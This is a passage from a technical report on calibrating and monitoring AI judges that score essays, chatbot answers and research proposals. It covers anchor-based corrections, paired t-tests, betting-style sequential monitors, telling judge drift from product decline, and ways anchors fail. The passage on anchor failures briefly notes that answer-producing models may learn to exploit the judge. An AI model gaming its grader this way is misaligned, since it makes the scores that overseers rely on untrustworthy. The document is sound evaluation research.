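In the August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli tested simple corrections on the Brazilian practice essays. In each of 200 trials, Sunkavalli drew some essays as anchors, used their human scores to calculate a correction for each judge, and applied it to 400 other essays. The table gives the average error across the judges, where each judge's error is the square root of its average squared difference from the human scores.

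| Correction | Number of anchors | Error (of 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the improvement. Equipercentile equating did worse than adding a constant, because it fitted accidental features of the anchors. The small advantage of linear equating could be due to chance.

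A large error remained because severity was only part of the problem. The squared error divides into two parts:

error² = (average difference)² + (spread of the differences)²

Amazon's Nova Lite had an error of 216 points and scored essays 148 points too low on average. Removing that bias would reduce the error to √(216² − 148²), or about 157 points. Llama 3.3 had an error of 183 points but scored essays only 30 points too high on average, so removing its bias would still leave an error of about 181. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores.

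Errors of this size matter near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though humans had scored them high enough to pass, and it wrongly passed 1%. After a constant correction from 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction cut total errors by more than half, but the increase in wrong passes could make it a bad choice for a safety test, where passing a dangerous answer may do far more harm than rejecting a harmless one. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

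The correction works far better for group averages. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to decline sharply. On average, calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the false decline almost exactly, and 95% of individual calibrations were within 13 points. A school could therefore track its average with a calibrated judge that was still too inaccurate to decide which students pass.

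A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with weak and strong work. Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's marks and comparing the judges with the other rater. If the same rater had been used for both steps, essays that the rater had overrated would have made the judges look harsh on strong work. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. One set had no such pattern, and on the remaining set the typical judge did the opposite.

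A judge's calibration on one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another. Five of the eleven judges differed in severity between the Brazilian and English essays by more than the limit in Sunkavalli's test, so a developer needs anchors for each kind of task.

### A monitor with 20 essays

Detecting a change in a judge requires less data than correcting its scores. The developer can compare the judge's new scores for the anchors with its old ones, without needing human scores. This works even after the provider has withdrawn the judge's old version, as long as the developer kept the old scores.

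Sunkavalli tested this by using a paired t-test to check whether the old and new scores of the same essays differed on average by more than chance would explain. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. When the version had not changed, the test gave a false alarm 4 to 6% of the time.

The change the test usually missed with 20 essays was a 19-point drop between two versions of Claude Opus. If the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the audit, the standard error of their average is 47 / √20, or about 10.5 points, with 20 essays and 4.7 points with 100. A 19-point shift is therefore easy to miss with 20 essays but obvious with 100. With about 100 essays, the test detected the Opus change 99% of the time.

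Weighted agreement with human scores was a less efficient alarm. With 20 essays it detected the large Sonnet change only 77% of the time.

### Checking continuously without false alarms

A company that monitors a product may want to check its judge after every new score, but an ordinary test's false-alarm rate applies only to a single check. If that rate is 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checks on overlapping data are not independent, but repeating them still raises the risk.

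Li measured the problem by simulating streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries. The method Li calls the industry default compares recent anchor scores with their normal level each time a new score arrives. When the judge never changed, this method gave a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams.

Li's alternative treats the evidence as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After the judge re-scores an anchor, the monitor multiplies the stake by

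1 + λ(g − q)

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor chooses λ from earlier results only. This bet gains if the judge has become more lenient, and a second bet with the opposite sign gains if it has become harsher.

If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bet is fair and no choice of λ can make the stake grow in the long run. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone looks. For the chatbot answers, Li ran ten bets, one in each direction for each of five criteria, and raised an alarm when any stake reached 100. The total chance of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%, and in the simulations it was 3%.

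Small changes take much longer to detect. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1 and the judge's scores rise by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap g rises by 0.1, so each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and without noise the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the scores rise by only 0.05, it takes 187 anchors. If the monitor re-scores one anchor for every five new items, the delay for the smaller rise is about 935 new items.

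Constant errors in the human scores do not cause false alarms, because they affect q and later values of g equally.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

The anchor stream is only half of Li's system. A cheap judge also scores every new item, and a stronger one scores a sample of them. This part sounds an alarm if scores for any topic and criterion fall clearly below their normal level. The strong judge also scores the anchors, so Li can combine the two alarms:

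| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | No, or more than W items later | The product got worse |
| Yes | Earlier, or up to W items later | The judge changed |

The waiting period W is necessary because a harsher judge can set off the product alarm before the judge has scored enough anchors to reveal the change. When both alarms sound close together, the verdict is that the judge changed, because the product alarm relied on that judge. This verdict doesn't rule out that the product also became worse.

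Li tested the rule with the two judge changes described earlier, a new Gemini version and a stricter prompt. The system used 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five new items. It detected the new version in all 60 chatbot streams and 50 of 60 summary streams, and never wrongly attributed the change to the product. This was an easy test of the rule, because the new version was mostly more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new items, the system detected the new version in only 4 of 60 streams.

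The stricter prompt was a harder test because it could set off the product alarm. In half of the 120 streams of each type, the product also got worse.

| Waiting period W | Chatbot streams in which the verdict blamed the product | Summary streams |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The system did better on summaries because the prompt had lowered those scores more, so the anchor alarm came sooner. Waiting longer before identifying a cause makes errors less likely, but it also delays the result when the product is getting worse. The system also missed some real declines. When only the product became worse, it correctly identified the product as the cause in 41 of 60 chatbot streams and 56 of 60 summary streams.

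This arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, with anchor scoring accounting for 20 of those percentage points. A cheaper version cost 21%, but it missed most declines in the product.

### Choosing a repair

Once a developer knows that a judge has changed, the next step depends on how. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on about 48 anchors, which takes about 200 calls, before relying on it. A quarter of their anchors were sound research proposals, a quarter had known flaws, and the rest were ordinary. The developer asks these questions in order:

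| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell items apart? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals score almost the same | Do not use the new judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Re-score the items or keep the old judge |
| Have scores moved across the pass mark? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of passes and fails | Calibrate on the anchors |

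The test detected the collapse of Mistral Small 3.2, but the score gap between sound and flawed proposals was unreliable by itself. When Zhang and Yang redrew the anchors at random, the gap signaled a problem only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign.

The ranking question is harder to use. Zhang and Yang found this warning sign in every pair they checked for it, so applying the question literally would mean re-scoring after every replacement. When they later tried the protocol on judges rented from OpenAI and DeepSeek, they applied only the other two questions, and the answer both times was to calibrate.

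For the OpenAI pair, they checked this advice on 220 further proposals. With calibration, disagreement about which proposals passed fell from 33% to 19%. Calibration could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because the conversion kept all the proposals in the same order.

Calibration helped much less with individual scores. The differences between the old and new Qwen scores had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, and the best straight-line conversion for the whole pool reduced it to 1.06. For Gemma, it fell from 1.33 to 1.29. The remaining disagreement was specific to particular proposals, which is why the protocol calls for re-scoring rather than calibration after an order shift.

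### How anchors fail

Anchors can be too similar to each other. The old Gemma judge gave Zhang and Yang's anchors scores between 6 and 8, and the line they fitted to those scores was

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

This converts a 7 to about 5.8, which is plausible, but a 4 to a negative score. On other proposals, the conversion increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Anchors need to cover the full range of quality the judge will score. Even a varied set can mislead, since GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the larger pool.

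A general anchor set can also miss a change that affects only one kind of work. If a tenth of the anchors involve code and a new judge scores code 0.2 lower, the overall average falls by only 0.02. Li accepts this weakness because a separate test for each topic would leave too few anchors per topic. Old anchors also can't reveal whether the models producing new answers have learned to exploit the judge.

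Anchors can leak into training data. A judge that had learned the anchors' human scores could reproduce them while its standard for other work drifted. To check for memorization, Sunkavalli gave judges the first 150 words of essays and compared their continuations with the real text. None of the judges showed signs of having memorized either collection, but Sunkavalli considers this a weak test. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen could identify 29% of their proposals by title, compared with 12% for the older one. Keeping anchors private reduces the risk, but a developer who rents a judge has to send the anchors to the provider each time they are re-scored.

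The human scores on anchor items can also become outdated. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot should give shorter answers and tells the judge to prefer them. Longer answers still have higher human scores in the anchor set, so the anchors will indicate drift even though the company intended the change. Li recommends having people periodically re-score the anchors by the current standard. To link an old anchor set to a new one, a developer should score both with the same judge before retiring the old set.

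Each conversion from one version's scale to the next adds some error. If each is off by about 6.6 points, as in Sunkavalli's version-change test, and the errors are independent, a chain of nine conversions is off by about 6.6 × √9, or 20 points. Calibrating every version directly on the original anchors avoids this buildup as long as those anchors remain suitable.

Finally, the human scores on the anchors can be wrong. Random errors partly cancel when there are many anchors, but if one lenient person scored them all, calibrating to those scores will make every judge as lenient as that person. The scale depends less on any one person if several people score each anchor and a Rasch model adjusts for differences in their severity.
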